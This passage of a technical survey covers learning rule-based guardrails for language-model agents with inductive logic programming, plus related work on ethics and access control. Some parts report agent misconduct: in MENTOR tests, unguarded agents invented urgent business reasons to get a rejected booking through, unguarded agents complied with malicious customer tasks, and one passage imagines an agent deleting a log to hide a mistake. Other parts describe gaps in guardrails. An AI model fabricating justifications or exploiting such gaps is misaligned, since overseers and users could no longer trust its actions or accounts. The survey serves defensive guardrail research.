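The learner must then find rules for `forbidden` that make every unsafe run unsafe and no safe run unsafe. ILASP can do this because its examples state what must follow from the rules and the background knowledge together. Take three short runs:

- Run 1, unsafe: read the settings, delete a log, create an archive, publish the archive.
- Run 2, safe: read the settings, delete a log, run the tests.
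- Run 3, safe: create an archive, upload it to an internal drive.

Run 2 shows that the first two actions of run 1 are allowed, and run 3 shows that the third is. Only publishing remains, so the learned rule forbids publishing. Without run 3, a rule against creating archives would fit just as well and have the same length. Safe runs that share as many steps as possible with the unsafe ones are therefore worth collecting.

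This reasoning fails if no single action was at fault, as when an agent reads stored credentials and then calls an outside service. The learner then needs a rule that mentions both steps. The reasoning also fails if the label records only the outcome. If an agent deleted a database that happened to have a backup, the run might be labeled safe, and the learner would then treat the deletion as allowed.

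### Learning from experts who break no rules

Some logs contain only allowed actions, as a record of expert driving may. An ordinary ILP system would learn no bans from such a log, because an empty set of bans fits it perfectly and is the shortest possible rule set.

Baert, Leroux and Simoens (2023), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Through Logic Constraint Inference*, infer the missing forbidden examples. They reason that if experts never take an attractive shortcut, a rule probably forbids it. Their method repeats four steps:

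1. Calculate how an agent would behave if it knew the goal but none of the rules.
2. Find the action in a particular situation that this agent would take most often but that no expert took, and label it forbidden.
3. Give ILASP the experts' actions as allowed examples and the inferred ones as forbidden examples, and have it find rules.
4. Remove everything the rules forbid from the agent's options, and start again.

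The second step comes from a probability model in which a run τ with total reward R(τ) has a probability proportional to e^R(τ). For a set of bans C and N expert runs,

P(expert runs) = [product of e^R(τ) over the expert runs] / Z(C)ᴺ,

where Z(C) is the sum of e^R(τ) over all the runs that C permits. A new ban that no expert broke leaves the top of the fraction unchanged and makes Z(C) smaller. The best ban is therefore the one that removes the most probability. If an agent unaware of the rules would take a shortcut half the time, banning the shortcut halves Z(C) and doubles the probability of each expert run. Ten expert runs become 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times as probable.

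Baert (2025), in *Learning Symbolic Representations from Demonstration for Interpretable Agent Behavior*, a doctoral thesis, reprints the study and its experiments. One used the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks to another peg, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With three disks, an agent that ignores the size rule needs five moves, while the shortest legal solution takes seven. The experts never used the five-move route, and the method learned a single rule:

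```
:- V1 < V2; on(V1,V2).
```

A rule with nothing before `:-` means that its conditions must never all be true at once, and the semicolon here means "and". The disks are numbered from largest to smallest, so the rule forbids a larger disk on top of a smaller one.

The other experiments used simulated cars at two junctions. The method learned 13 rules for a junction with traffic lights and seven for a junction where drivers give way to cars from the right. Most of the rules keep cars on the road and out of the wrong lane. Others require a car to stop at a red light or stand still when another car approaches from the right. Baert then trained 400 new agents by trial and error and measured how likely they were to break at least one traffic rule.

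| What the agent received | Lights, during training | Lights, after training | Give way, during training | Give way, after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 32% | 3.6% | 13% | 0.43% |
| Inferred forbidden actions only | 25% | 1.1% | 9% | 0.36% |
| Learned rules | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The inferred actions helped only a little because each one applies to a single situation, whereas a rule covers many. The agents could not choose an action that the learned rules forbade, so the zeros mean that the rules covered the traffic laws the agents would otherwise have broken. The zeros do not measure how many legal actions the rules also blocked. In a separate test, false alarms became rarer with more expert runs. If the lights happened to be green in every run, for example, the learner could produce a rule that a car must never be in front of a red light.

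The rules also worked at a third junction, which combined traffic lights with giving way, after someone redefined the predicates for its roads. During training there, agents without rules had a 22% chance of breaking a traffic law, compared with 0% for agents with both sets of rules.

This method would be hard to apply to a language-model agent. It has to go through every possible state and action, which is feasible for a small junction but not for a computer with a shell. It also assumes that experts never break the rules and that they avoid a shortcut because it is forbidden, when they may not know about it.

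*Learning Logic Constraints from Demonstration*, a workshop paper by Baert, Leroux and Simoens, tested how well a ban can be learned when some demonstrations violate it. The task was to cross a map with a prohibited area, and the learner was a neural network whose weights can be read as rules, rather than ILP. The paper measured the overlap between the learned and true prohibited areas, which is the area in both divided by the area in at least one. The overlap was 0.86 when every expert obeyed the ban, 0.81 when 10% of the runs ignored it, 0.67 at 20% and 0.40 at 30%. The paper describes the method as robust up to 20%, but at that level a third of the combined area is either wrongly prohibited or wrongly allowed. A log of habitual approvals could easily contain errors on this scale for the few actions that matter.

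### Treating everything unfamiliar as forbidden

In *Learning Safety Constraints From Demonstration Using One-Class Decision Trees*, Baert, Leroux and Simoens (2023) used expert demonstrations and no forbidden examples. A one-class decision tree divides measurements such as speed and distance to the next car into ranges, based on where the expert's values cluster. These ranges form boxes that contain the expert's behaviour, and everything outside the boxes counts as forbidden.

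This gives many unnecessary rules, so the method then trains a new agent under the rules and drops any rule that the agent hardly ever breaks. In the paper's example of a robot crossing a map, the only remaining rule forbids the area that the robot would otherwise cut through.

In simulated driving tasks based on German motorway recordings, agents with learned rules left the road less often and had fewer collisions than agents without them. But some of the rules were questionable. One set a minimum speed, which would forbid a car from stopping in a traffic jam. The authors call another debatable because it pushes the car into a lane further left.

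The rules also depended on the task that the experts were doing. A simulated robot that learned to reach a goal under rules from that same task earned a reward of 13.9 and had a safety cost of 27.9. With rules from a box-pushing task, the safety cost fell to 4.5, but mainly because the robot achieved almost nothing, earning a reward of 0.5.

The theory also has a gap. It relies on the safe region being convex, meaning that the region contains the straight line between any two of its points. The paper states that a union of boxes is always convex, but two boxes can form an L, which is not convex, as in the paper's own example. Without that guarantee, support for the method has to come from the experiments.

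Newer work has moved on from both of these methods. Later chapters of Baert's thesis cover learning the order of the steps in a task from demonstrations, rather than learning which actions are forbidden. *ILCL* (2025) learns constraints in temporal logic, a language for statements about what happens over time. It searches by swapping parts between candidate formulas, so nobody has to supply a template for the rule in advance.

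### Making forbidden examples to order

In 2026, *Learning Compositional Symbolic Task Rules from Demonstrations with Inductive Logic Programming* took the more direct approach of generating forbidden examples. A simulated robot had to build towers with stone blocks at the bottom, then brick, then glass. The authors made incorrect towers by swapping blocks, choosing the wrong place or adding blocks that did not belong. They then used Popper to learn rules in three stages: which material belongs at each level, what counts as a tower, and where towers may stand.

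The learner needed 243 examples on average to get all the rules right. When the authors chose the examples by hand so that each one excluded more of the wrong rules, 77 were enough. The rules also worked for taller towers, new blocks and new sites, although the authors supplied the fact that wood belongs at the fourth level.

Developers could do something similar with an agent's log, for instance by changing the recipient of an allowed email, but somebody would have to decide whether the changed email is forbidden. In the robot study, a program that already contained the correct rules labelled every example, so the labels had no mistakes. The researchers also wrote the predicates and set the language bias by hand. The figure of 77 is therefore closer to a best case than to a forecast for real agents.

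### Bans or permissions?

Wherever the labels come from, some actions will resemble none of the labelled examples, and the designer has to choose whether to allow or block them. A list of bans allows unfamiliar actions, while a list of permissions blocks them. In the previous section, bans on deleting system files and users' files let the agent delete a database backup. A list that permitted only reading files and deleting temporary ones would have blocked that deletion, but it would also block the first harmless command of any new kind.

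Juba, Le and Stern (2021), in *Safe Learning of Lifted Action Models*, show what the cautious choice can guarantee. Their algorithm, safe action-model learning (SAM), learns when a planner may use an action. It initially requires every condition it can express, including contradictory ones, so no action is possible. For each successful action it observes, it removes that action's requirements that were false when the action began and records what the action changed.

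In one example, a truck that is at A and not at B moves to B. SAM therefore removes the conditions "not at the starting point" and "already at the destination". It keeps "at the starting point", which is necessary, and "not at the destination", which is redundant but harmless. Because the rule refers to any truck and any two places, this one example is enough to cover moves between other places.

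SAM never removes a condition that is really necessary, so any plan that satisfies its conditions will work. No other model that the same runs can prove safe permits more plans. The cost is that SAM may reject plans that would have worked, because it has not yet seen enough to remove an unnecessary condition. Juba and colleagues limit this cost with a formula for the number of runs needed:

m ≥ (1/ε) × (2 ln 3 × K + ln(1/δ)).

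K is the number of ways to apply each kind of fact to the objects in each action. With that many runs, SAM has a probability of at least 1 − δ of failing on no more than a share ε of new problems of the same kind. In a small delivery example with three actions, K is 6. If ε and δ are both 5%, the formula gives 20 × (13.2 + 3.0), or 324 runs. For an agent with a K of 2,000, it would give about 88,000. These figures are for the worst case. In tests on 12 standard planning domains, SAM learned the correct model from at most two runs.

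Here, "safe" means only that an action will work as the planner expects, so a command that leaks a secret can still count as safe. To learn permissions in this way, we would have to treat every recorded action as proof that the action was permitted. One careless approval would then be enough to make SAM permanently drop a necessary condition.

SAM also requires an action's conditions to be joined by "and", with no "or". Suppose an agent may delete a file if the file is temporary or if the agent created it. In one run, the agent deletes a temporary file it did not create. In another, it deletes a file it created that is not temporary. SAM removes the condition "created by the agent" after the first run and "temporary" after the second, so the learned rule allows the agent to delete any file. Juba and colleagues also assume that the learner can observe the whole state and that actions always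 have the same effects. Neither assumption holds for most agents on the internet.

A designer can choose a different default for each tool. For deletion, payments and publishing, where a single miss can do serious harm, it makes sense to allow only the actions that the rules permit. Reading and searching are better handled by blocking only what the rules ban, because constant false alarms would lead people to switch the guardrail off. Anthropic has a version of this in Claude Code, where the classifier should never approve certain actions, such as sending secrets outside the company, even if the user asks. The user has to leave auto mode or run the command personally.

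## What can a learned rule say about an action, and what can it not say?

A rule can only ban or permit actions as precisely as it can describe them. The simplest rules check whether a single action has a few yes-or-no properties. Richer rules compare the action's arguments, allow exceptions, or refer to earlier steps and count them. Agent policies often need these richer rules, which are harder to learn.

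### Properties, relations and exceptions

Take an agent that serves the customers of an online shop. The simplest kind of rule joins several properties of one action:

```
forbidden(A) :- cancels(A), already_shipped(A).
```

Aleph, Popper, ILASP and FastLAS can all learn rules such as "an action is forbidden if it cancels an order and the order has already shipped."

A rule about refunds has to relate one argument to another. Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, use a shop policy from τ-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks. Under this policy, a refund must go to the original payment method or to an existing gift card. Leaving gift cards aside for the moment, the ban is

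```
forbidden(A) :- refunds(A, O, M), paid_with(O, P), M \= P.
```

An action is forbidden if it refunds order O to payment method M, the customer paid for O with P, and M differs from P.

This version goes wrong when a customer has split a payment between a card and PayPal. Each method differs from the other, so the rule blocks a refund to either. Negation as failure solves this problem and also adds the exception for gift cards:

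```
forbidden(A) :- refunds(A, O, M), not paid_with(O, M), not gift_card(M).
```

An action is now forbidden if it refunds O to M and there is no record that the customer paid for O with M, and none that M is a gift card. The rule still doesn't check whose gift card it is. The condition Kamath and colleagues publish for this policy has the same gap, since it accepts any payment method whose name contains "gift_card". Another rule or the refund tool would have to check the owner.

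Cropper and Dumančić show why exceptions are useful with an example of three birds that fly and a penguin that does not. "A bird flies unless it is a penguin" fits all four, but a learner that cannot use `not` in its rules would struggle to find any general rule. Aleph, ILASP and FastLAS can learn this kind of rule, but Cropper and Morel's original Popper could not.

### When a fact is missing

Exceptions make the rules depend on good records. Here are a ban and a permission for an office agent that needs explicit permission to send anything:

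```
forbidden(A) :- opens(A, D), requested_by(A, U), not authorised(U, D).
permitted(A) :- sends(A, D, R), not confidential(D).
```

The first rule forbids opening a document for a user who has no authorisation on record. If the personnel office forgot to record one, the agent refuses a legitimate request. The second rule permits sending any document that has no confidentiality marking on record. If nobody marked the contract, the agent may send it to anyone. The user will probably complain about the refusal, but the leak may go unnoticed.

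The result depends on the kind of rule and on whether the missing fact comes after `not`:

| Kind of rule | Missing fact is a plain condition | Missing fact comes after `not` |
|---|---|---|
| Ban | action goes ahead | action is blocked |
| Permission | action is blocked | action goes ahead |

Like the permission above, a ban on sending documents marked confidential therefore lets the agent send confidential documents that nobody has marked. A ban on sending any document not marked as public is safer, but it causes more false alarms.

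Labelling actions as allowed or forbidden may not be enough to lead a learner to the safer ban. Suppose every document in the log is marked either confidential or public. The conditions `confidential(D)` and `not public(D)` then agree on every example and have the same length, so the learner has no basis for choosing between them. They differ only on unmarked documents, which a ban using `not public(D)` would cover and one using `confidential(D)` would not. The developers can add examples with unmarked documents, or use the language bias to exclude `confidential(D)`.

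A guardrail could also have the agent ask its user about gaps in the record. *Abducing Compliance of Incomplete Event Logs* (2016) presents a method for finding assumptions that, together with the recorded events, would satisfy the rules. It distinguishes conditional compliance, which depends on such assumptions, from strong compliance. If an agent's next call is only conditionally compliant, the agent could ask its user whether the assumption is true.

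### Order and counts

A rule about order needs to know when each step happened. If each step in a run has a number, the number can serve as both the action's name and its time:

```
reads(3, salaries).          secret(3, salaries).
sends(7, salaries, eve).     outsider(eve).
```

At step 3 the agent read the salary data, and the file system reported that the data was secret at that time. At step 7 it tries to send the same data to Eve, who is an outsider. The following rule blocks step 7:

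```
forbidden(T2) :- sends(T2, D, R), outsider(R),
                 reads(T1, D), secret(T1, D), T1 < T2.
```

Sending data D to recipient R at time T2 is forbidden if R is an outsider and the agent read D at an earlier time T1, when D was secret.

A rule that looks at one event at a time cannot express this. In a second run, the company might have already published the salaries, so the file system does not report them as secret at step 3. The message to Eve at step 7 is the same in both runs. A rule that tests only step 7 must block both messages or neither, but a reviewer would forbid only the one in the first run. The rules learned in AutoSpec have this limitation. A developer could attach a predicate such as `contains_secret_read_earlier` to step 7, but would then be writing the part about order by hand.

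Applying the time-stamped rule also requires knowing that both steps involve the same data. If the agent summarises the salaries in its own words, a person or program has to record that the summary contains them.

A count looks back over many steps at once:

```
forbidden(T) :- deletes(T, F), earlier_deletes(T, N), N >= 100.
```

Deleting file F at time T is forbidden if the agent has already made at least 100 deletions in the run. The background knowledge defines `earlier_deletes`, which counts those deletions. Answer set programming also has built-in counts and sums.

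The number 100 is hard to learn. Aleph can put a specific number into a rule if the user allows it, but many numbers may fit the labels. If the highest count in an allowed example was 40 and the lowest in a forbidden one was 2,000, then any whole number from 41 to 2,000 works as the threshold. All 1,960 of these rules have the same length, so length can't be used to choose between them, and a person should set the threshold.

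### Duties, and duties after a breach

An agent could obey every ban by doing nothing, so policies also contain obligations, such as archiving a security report or completing the booking a customer asked for. An agent breaks an obligation by leaving a step out, and this only becomes certain when the run ends or a deadline passes. *Governing Governance* (2017) contrasts the norm against murder, which has no element of time, with everyday duties, which often have deadlines. It describes logics in which an obligation persists from one state to the next until someone fulfills it.

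A ban can enforce some obligations by stopping the agent from finishing:

```
forbidden(T) :- finishes(T), runs_scan(S), not archived(S).
```

A rule can forbid the agent to finish if it has run a security scan and has not archived the report. This works only if finishing is a call that the guardrail can refuse, and a run that crashes ends without making that call. The ban also doesn't specify what the agent should do next, and no ban can make an agent act before a deadline.

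Some duties, which philosophers call contrary-to-duty obligations, arise only after another rule has been broken. For example, an agent must not send client data to outsiders, but if it does, it must tell the privacy officer. *Logical Modalities within the European AI Act* (2025) finds such obligations in the EU's AI law. Notified bodies, the organisations that assess whether AI systems conform to the law, have duties under Article 31, and violating them creates a further obligation.

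Standard deontic logic, the basic logic of obligation, handles these cases badly. Something is obligatory in this logic if it is true in every ideal world, where everything is as it should be. No ideal world contains a leak, so reporting one cannot be obligatory. *On How Kelsenian Jurisprudence and Intuitionistic Logic help to avoid Contrary-to-Duty paradoxes* (2018) discusses a well-known puzzle from 1963 about a man called Jones. Its four statements give his duty, what he ought to do if he fulfils it, what he ought to do if he does not, and the fact that he does not. They seem compatible, but their usual translation into standard deontic logic is contradictory.

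*Modeling Contrary-to-Duty with CP-nets* (2020) argues that the logic needs several levels of preference. In the example, no leak is best, a reported leak is worse, and an unreported leak is worst. Two labels, safe and unsafe, can't capture all three levels. A reviewer would mark both runs with a leak as unsafe, and a ban on leaking would explain both labels, so nothing in the data would lead the learner to add a duty to report. Learning that duty would require information about which of the two unsafe runs was worse.

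Researchers also disagree about whether temporal logic can express such norms. Linear temporal logic (LTL) adds operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until" to ordinary logic. *Thou Shalt is not You Will* (2014) uses a paradox about obligations, permissions and duties after a breach to argue that LTL may be unsuitable for real-life norms. Alechina and Dastani (2016) reply in *Expressibility of Norms in Temporal Logic* that the paradox rules out only one translation, which reads "obligatory" as "always true" and "permitted" as "eventually true".

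The reply seems right, since LTL can easily express the rule that every leak must eventually be followed by a report. But if one specification contains both "never leak" and "report every leak", nothing the agent does after a leak can satisfy it. A guardrail that allows a call only if the whole specification can still be satisfied would block every later call, including the report. The designer therefore has to keep the rules separate and record which ones the agent has broken.

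### What agent policies need

Two recent systems make language-model agents follow rules about duties and the order of actions. Both give an idea of the rules a learner would have to produce, although neither learns its rules with ILP.

In one test of Agent-C, a system by Kamath and colleagues, a customer asked to return a camera. An agent guarded by DynaGuard, a language model that judges actions against a written policy, disclosed the order details before checking who she was. Agent-C's rule lets the agent open an order only if it has already looked up the user by email, the lookup succeeded, and the user it found owns that order. The rule therefore combines the sequence of calls, a relation between arguments, the result of an earlier call, and the current state of the shop's database.

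Before a call runs, Agent-C adds it to the trace and has a solver check whether any continuation could still satisfy the rules. If none could, the language model has to generate a different call.

The table gives the results for Claude Sonnet 4.5 on ordinary τ-bench tasks. The last two columns show how often the agent completed the task within the policy.

| Tasks | Followed policy, no guardrail | Followed policy, Agent-C | Completed task, no guardrail | Completed task, Agent-C |
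|---|---|---|---|---|
| 115 retail | 93.0% | 100% | 76.5% | 80.5% |
| 50 airline | 70.0% | 100% | 42.0% | 43.5% |

Kamath and colleagues also wrote 17 retail tasks with a malicious user. Without a guardrail, the agent did what the user wanted in 29% of them, compared with 0% under Agent-C. Agent-C is designed to return only calls that comply with the encoded rules, so its perfect scores for following the policy are expected. The completion rates are more informative because they show that the agent could still do its job with the rules in place.

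*MENTOR* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) goes further with obligations. It uses a language model to translate a company's procedural manual into LTL formulas and separate limits on arguments. In the main example, an agent arranging a business trip must check the distance before booking, must not book a flight for a trip under 500 km, and may book business class only if there is an urgent reason and no economy seat.

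MENTOR treats the booking as an unfulfilled duty and prevents the agent from finishing until the booking succeeds or the number of calls reaches a limit. When it blocks a call, it suggests one that would comply, such as the same booking in economy class. Blocking a call without suggesting an alternative can leave the agent stuck. On a similar task, the rules in another system, AgentSpec, blocked the business-class request in 13 of 20 runs but offered no alternative, and in five runs the agent booked no flight.

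Anand and colleagues ran each task five times and counted it as a success only if all five runs succeeded. For Claude Haiku 4.5, MENTOR raised the success rate from 64% to 72% on 47 workplace tasks and from 23% to 26% on 57 retail tasks. Both gains are small relative to the standard errors of six or seven percentage points. A much weaker model, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, went from 0% to 76% on 51 banking tasks with MENTOR.

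Missing facts cause problems here too. MENTOR treats a missing field in a tool's output as empty, so a condition like "the last check did not report a fault" could hold only because nobody ran a check. Anand and colleagues say that a rule that depends on an earlier lookup must explicitly require that lookup.

### What ILP would have to search

The rule about the salaries uses four variables and five predicates, counting `<`. Filling the predicates' arguments with these variables gives 116 possible conditions, and there are about 160 million ways to choose five of them. The learner can avoid most of these combinations if the user declares the type of each argument. If two of the variables are times, one is data and one is a recipient, only 11 conditions fit the declared types, and there are 462 ways to choose five. Cropper and Dumančić describe mode declarations, which specify these types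 and also limit how often a predicate may appear in a rule.

A rule that requires an earlier step is harder to learn than one that forbids a sequence. To block the message to Eve, it is enough to find one earlier step that read the secret. To block access to Sofia's order, the guardrail has to establish that no earlier step identified her. In ILP this takes a helper predicate:

```
identified(T) :- opens_order(T, O), owner(O, U), finds_user(S, U), S < T.
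forbidden(T) :- opens_order(T, O), not identified(T).
```

Under the first rule, the customer counts as identified at time T if the agent opens order O, user U owns O, and the agent found U's account at an earlier time S. The second rule forbids opening an order when the customer is not identified. The log labels actions as forbidden or allowed but has no labels for `identified`, so the learner has to work out both rules together, which is called predicate invention. If a developer supplies the first rule, the learner only has to find the second, which has three literals, while the two together have eight.

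*Machine learning in business process management* (2024) lists studies from 2007 and 2009 that used ILP to learn constraints on order from the logs of business processes. That field often uses Declare, a language of ready-made constraint templates. *Investigating Differences between Graphical and Textual Declarative Process Models* (2015) divides these constraints into relation constraints, negation constraints, and existence constraints, which set how often an activity must happen. *Process discovery on deviant traces and other stranger things* (2021) looks for a set of Declare constraints that separates positive traces, which satisfy every constraint, from negative traces, which violate at least one.

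Templates keep the search small. An agent with 50 tools has 2,450 ordered pairs of different tools, so ten templates that each relate two tools give 24,500 possible constraints. But basic templates mention only the names of the activities, and a rule such as "never send after reading" would stop almost all useful work. Anand and colleagues describe the same problem with flights, where a rule that ignores which route the agent checked would ban flights on every route because of one short trip.

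An automaton, an abstract machine that changes state as events occur, can also represent their order. The survey *Reinforcement Learning with Knowledge Representation and Reasoning* (Yu, Ye and Zhuo, 2023) cites work that used ILP to learn automata whose states mark the stages of a task. It notes that most such methods assume the learner can detect each event without error, which can be difficult in practice.

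Learning duties would also require different examples. To learn that an agent must archive its scan report, the learner needs runs that are unsafe only because this step is missing. An ordinary log of approved and refused calls covers only calls the agent proposed, so it doesn't mark a missing call as a violation.

### Limits of the logic and limits of the facts

Logic programs can express more than the examples so far suggest. Cropper and Dumančić note that logic programs with function symbols, which can build structures such as lists, are as powerful as any programming language. Such a program can therefore express any condition that a computer can calculate from the recorded facts. However, a query in such a language may never finish, and a guardrail must return an answer before the call runs. Datalog, a more restricted language, avoids this problem but can express less.

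The logic behind the rules described here has no built-in way to calculate likelihoods, because a rule either applies or does not. Suppose a rule blocks any step with more than a 5% chance of leaking data. It would allow an agent to take ten steps that each have an independent 1% chance, although the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 9.6%. A developer could supply the probabilities and write the calculation into the background knowledge. Probabilistic logic programming builds such calculations into the language, and Cropper and Dumančić name ProbFOIL and SLIPCOVER as learners that use probabilities.

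Most of the other limits come from the facts, since no rule can separate cases that look identical in the log. *Discriminative Rule Learning for Outcome-Guided Process Model Discovery* (2025) gives a small example with six cases, each consisting of the same three activities in some order. Two of the cases have the same order, but one is labelled desirable and the other undesirable, so whatever made the difference is not in the log. Similarly, if a manager approves an exception over the phone, the approval is not in the log.

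Intent is usually missing from the record as well. An agent that deletes a log to free up disk space makes the same call as one that deletes it to hide a mistake. Sometimes the record contains a useful substitute. In tests of MENTOR, agents without a guardrail often invented an urgent business need after the booking tool rejected their request for business class. MENTOR accepts such a reason only if the user stated it in the original request. This catches reasons the agent invents, although a user could still lie.

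Harm can also build up from steps that are harmless on their own. If an agent may refund up to $100 without approval, it can make 60 refunds of $90 and pay out $5,400 without approval. A rule can add these up, but only if its facts include refunds from earlier runs and from other agents.

Other combinations are harder to foresee. Suppose an agent reports that the average salary in a team of five is $50,000. After one person leaves, it reports an average of $48,000 for the remaining four, whose pay has not changed. Anyone who sees both reports can calculate that the person who left earned $58,000. A logical rule can express this calculation, but a learner is unlikely to find it unless somebody has already thought of the danger and supplied the arithmetic.

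Some effects have no predicate, so a rule cannot refer to them. For example, a reply to a customer may be accurate and authorised but humiliating. Predicate invention would not help, because it only builds new predicates from existing ones, and none of those describes a message's tone. A developer could add a predicate such as `humiliating(Message)`, but a person or another model would then have to judge every message, and the rule would be only as reliable as those judgements.

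## What has been learned from judged actions in ethics, access control and aviation?

Researchers were learning rules from judged actions long before language-model agents existed, some with ILP and some with related methods. The judgements came from ethicists, company access logs and, most recently, aviation incident reports. The aviation work has the best results, but the rules were tested on only 88 examples.

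### Principles from ethicists' judgements

*An Approach to Computing Ethics* (Anderson, Anderson and Armen, 2006) describes MedEthEx, a system that learned a principle for one medical dilemma. When a competent adult patient refuses a treatment the doctor recommends, the doctor can try again to change the patient's mind or accept the refusal. MedEthEx scores each option on three duties: avoiding harm, doing good and respecting the patient's autonomy. The scores run from −2 for a serious violation to +2 for maximal satisfaction.

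An ethicist then says which option is preferable, and the learner uses the differences between the two options' scores. These comparisons contain information that "allowed" and "forbidden" labels lack, such as which of two bad outcomes is worse. MedEthEx learned from four cases. Each number in the table is the preferable option's score minus the other option's.

| What the patient refuses, and why | Preferable | Avoid harm | Do good | Autonomy |
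|---|---|---|---|---|
| A life-saving antibiotic, on long-held religious grounds | accept | −4 | −4 | +3 |
| A drug that would only ease the symptoms of a virus, because of false rumours | accept | 0 | −2 | +2 |
| Chemotherapy that would add a few months of life, in the false belief that the cancer is gone | try again | +2 | +2 | −2 |
| Simple surgery on a facial growth, apparently out of depression | try again | 0 | +4 | −2 |

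A simpler learner that gives each duty a positive weight and compares the totals cannot fit these cases. If the weights for harm, good and autonomy are h, g and a, the chemotherapy case requires 2h + 2g > 2a, so h + g must be greater than a. The antibiotic case requires 3a > 4h + 4g, so h + g must also be less than three quarters of a, which is a contradiction. Anderson and colleagues give the weakness of linear weights as one reason for using ILP.

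MedEthEx learned four alternative clauses, each a list of minimum differences. One of them is

avoid harm ≥ 1, do good ≥ −4, autonomy ≥ −2.

The lowest possible difference is −4, so the middle condition excludes nothing. Under this clause, an option is preferable if it is at least one point better at avoiding harm and no more than two points worse on autonomy. When the patient's decision is fully autonomous, trying again is three points worse on autonomy, so the clause does not apply. Under the four clauses together, the doctor should try again if the refusal is not fully autonomous and accepting it would either cause some harm or deprive the patient of a major benefit.

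This principle covers all 18 combinations of two levels of autonomy, three of harm and three of benefit. It is based on verdicts from the project's own ethicist and the views of two other philosophers, so the result doesn't show how many other ethicists would agree.

*GenEth* (Anderson and Anderson, 2014) extended the method to other dilemmas and let the ethicist add duties along the way. If two cases have identical scores but opposite verdicts, GenEth detects the contradiction, and the ethicist must add a duty or use a finer scale. The same check would find allowed and forbidden calls in an agent's log that no rule can separate.

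GenEth begins with a principle under which every option is preferable to every other. It raises the minimum differences until the principle no longer covers any case in which the first option is the worse one. If this also excludes a correct case, it adds another clause. The conditions therefore stay loose. In one example, a car has to decide whether to take control from a driver who is speeding, drifting out of lane or about to hit something. From six cases and five duties, GenEth learned that one option is preferable to another if at least one of these holds:

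- It is better at keeping the car in its lane.
- It is better at preventing a collision.
- It is better at preventing imminent harm to people.
- It is better at keeping to the speed limit, and at most one point worse at preventing imminent harm.
- It is at most one point worse on each of lane-keeping, the driver's autonomy, the speed limit and imminent harm.

This principle fits all six cases but gives contradictory answers in an obvious seventh. Suppose a driver is staying in lane but heading for a parked car, and the automatic system could swerve out of the lane to avoid it. The second condition makes swerving preferable because it better prevents a collision, while the first makes leaving the driver in control preferable because it better keeps the car in its lane. Anderson and Anderson acknowledge that so few cases cannot cover everything, and expect further cases to refine the principle.

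An "Ethical Turing Test" compared GenEth's answers with those of five ethicists on 28 questions about assisted driving, search and rescue, medication reminders and patients who refuse treatment. The ethicists agreed with the system in 123 of 140 answers, or 88%, and a majority agreed with it on every question. But one of the five worked on the project and agreed with all 28 answers. Without that ethicist, the figure is 95 of 112, or 85%. About 60% of the questions were also training cases, on which GenEth's principles were certain to match the trainer's judgements. For those questions, the test measures whether other ethicists share those judgements.

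MedEthEx and GenEth show that a handful of expert judgements can produce a short, readable principle. Both represent each case as a row of numbers, so they provide little evidence about learning rules that involve relations, where ILP is most useful. Anderson and Anderson write that their problem does not seem to require predicate logic.

### Changing rules that already exist

A company that deploys an agent usually has some rules already, and adding bans cannot loosen them. *Normative Design using Inductive Learning* (Corapi, Russo and colleagues, 2011) describes a way to revise existing rules with ILP. The method is for designers of "normative frameworks", which are formal rules about what the members of a system may, must and must not do.

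The designer writes use cases, each with a sequence of events and the outcome that should follow. If the current rules give a different outcome, the learner looks for the smallest revision that corrects it. It can delete a rule, add a conclusion without conditions, or add or remove one condition, and each counts as one change. A new rule with two conditions therefore counts as three changes.

The rule `forbidden(A) :- deletes(A).` conflicts with a new use case in which the agent should be able to delete a temporary file. Adding the condition `outside_temp(A)` fixes the problem with one change. Deleting the whole rule also takes one change, and the only thing that excludes this fix is an older use case in which the rules must stop the agent from deleting a thesis. The designer therefore needs to keep the old cases. Corapi and colleagues compare this to regression testing, in which programmers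 rerun old tests after every change.

The designer also chooses which rules the learner may revise. For example, a company could let the learner revise its rules on file deletion but not its ban on sending passwords to outsiders.

### Logs that already say "permit" or "deny"

Access-control systems decide which employees may use which resources, and many log every request with the decision. Policy-mining researchers derive rules from these logs. The doctoral thesis *Preventing privilege abuse using policy analysis and policy mining* (Cotrini Jimenez, 2019) gives the example of a firm with a trading department and a technology department. The intended rule is that a user has a permission if the user and the permission belong to the same department. This rule relates the user to the permission, much like the relational rules that ILP learns.

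The logs provide plenty of labels, but a label only records what the old policy did. In the thesis's example, a misconfigured policy gives Bob a permission that belongs to the other department and leaves Charlie without one he should have. If both try to use these permissions, the log will show a permit for Bob and a denial for Charlie. A learner that fits the log perfectly will reproduce both mistakes.

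Logs are also sparse, because most possible requests never occur. *Mining ABAC Rules from Sparse Logs* (Cotrini, Weghorn and Basin, 2018) addresses this problem for attribute-based access control (ABAC), in which permissions depend on properties of the user and the resource. Suppose a hospital has ten wards, each with 20 nurses and 100 patients. Nurses should open only the records of patients on their own ward, so 20,000 combinations of nurse and patient are proper and 180,000 are improper. The log contains 5,000 different requests, of which 4,999 were proper and granted. The other was a nurse's request for a record from another ward, which was refused.

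Two rules compete:

```
permitted(N, P) :- nurse(N), patient(P).
permitted(N, P) :- nurse(N), patient(P), works_on(N, W), lies_on(P, W).
```

The first rule lets any nurse open any record and gets one logged request wrong. The second requires nurse and patient to share a ward and gets every logged request right. If a learner adds the number of literals to the number of errors, the first rule scores 3 + 1 = 4 and the second scores 5. The learner picks the first rule because its score is lower, and that rule grants all 180,000 improper requests. A test on the same log would show the rule to be 99.98% accurate. Nurses rarely ask for records they should not see, so the log contains almost no requests that a rule that grants too much would get wrong.

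Errors that permit too much also tend to last longer. Cotrini Jimenez points out that users quickly notice when they lack a permission they need, whereas an unnecessary permission may tempt somebody to abuse it. The thesis cites Barings Bank, which went bankrupt in 1995 after an employee made unauthorised investments.

Cotrini Jimenez's thesis presents two approaches to mining access control policies, neither of which is an ILP system. The Rhapsody algorithm is guaranteed to find exactly the rules that are significant, reliable and succinct, which roughly means that they cover enough of the log, do not grant too much and are no longer than necessary. Unicorn is a general method for building policy miners from a probability model, and the thesis reports that an ABAC miner built with it outperforms Rhapsody.

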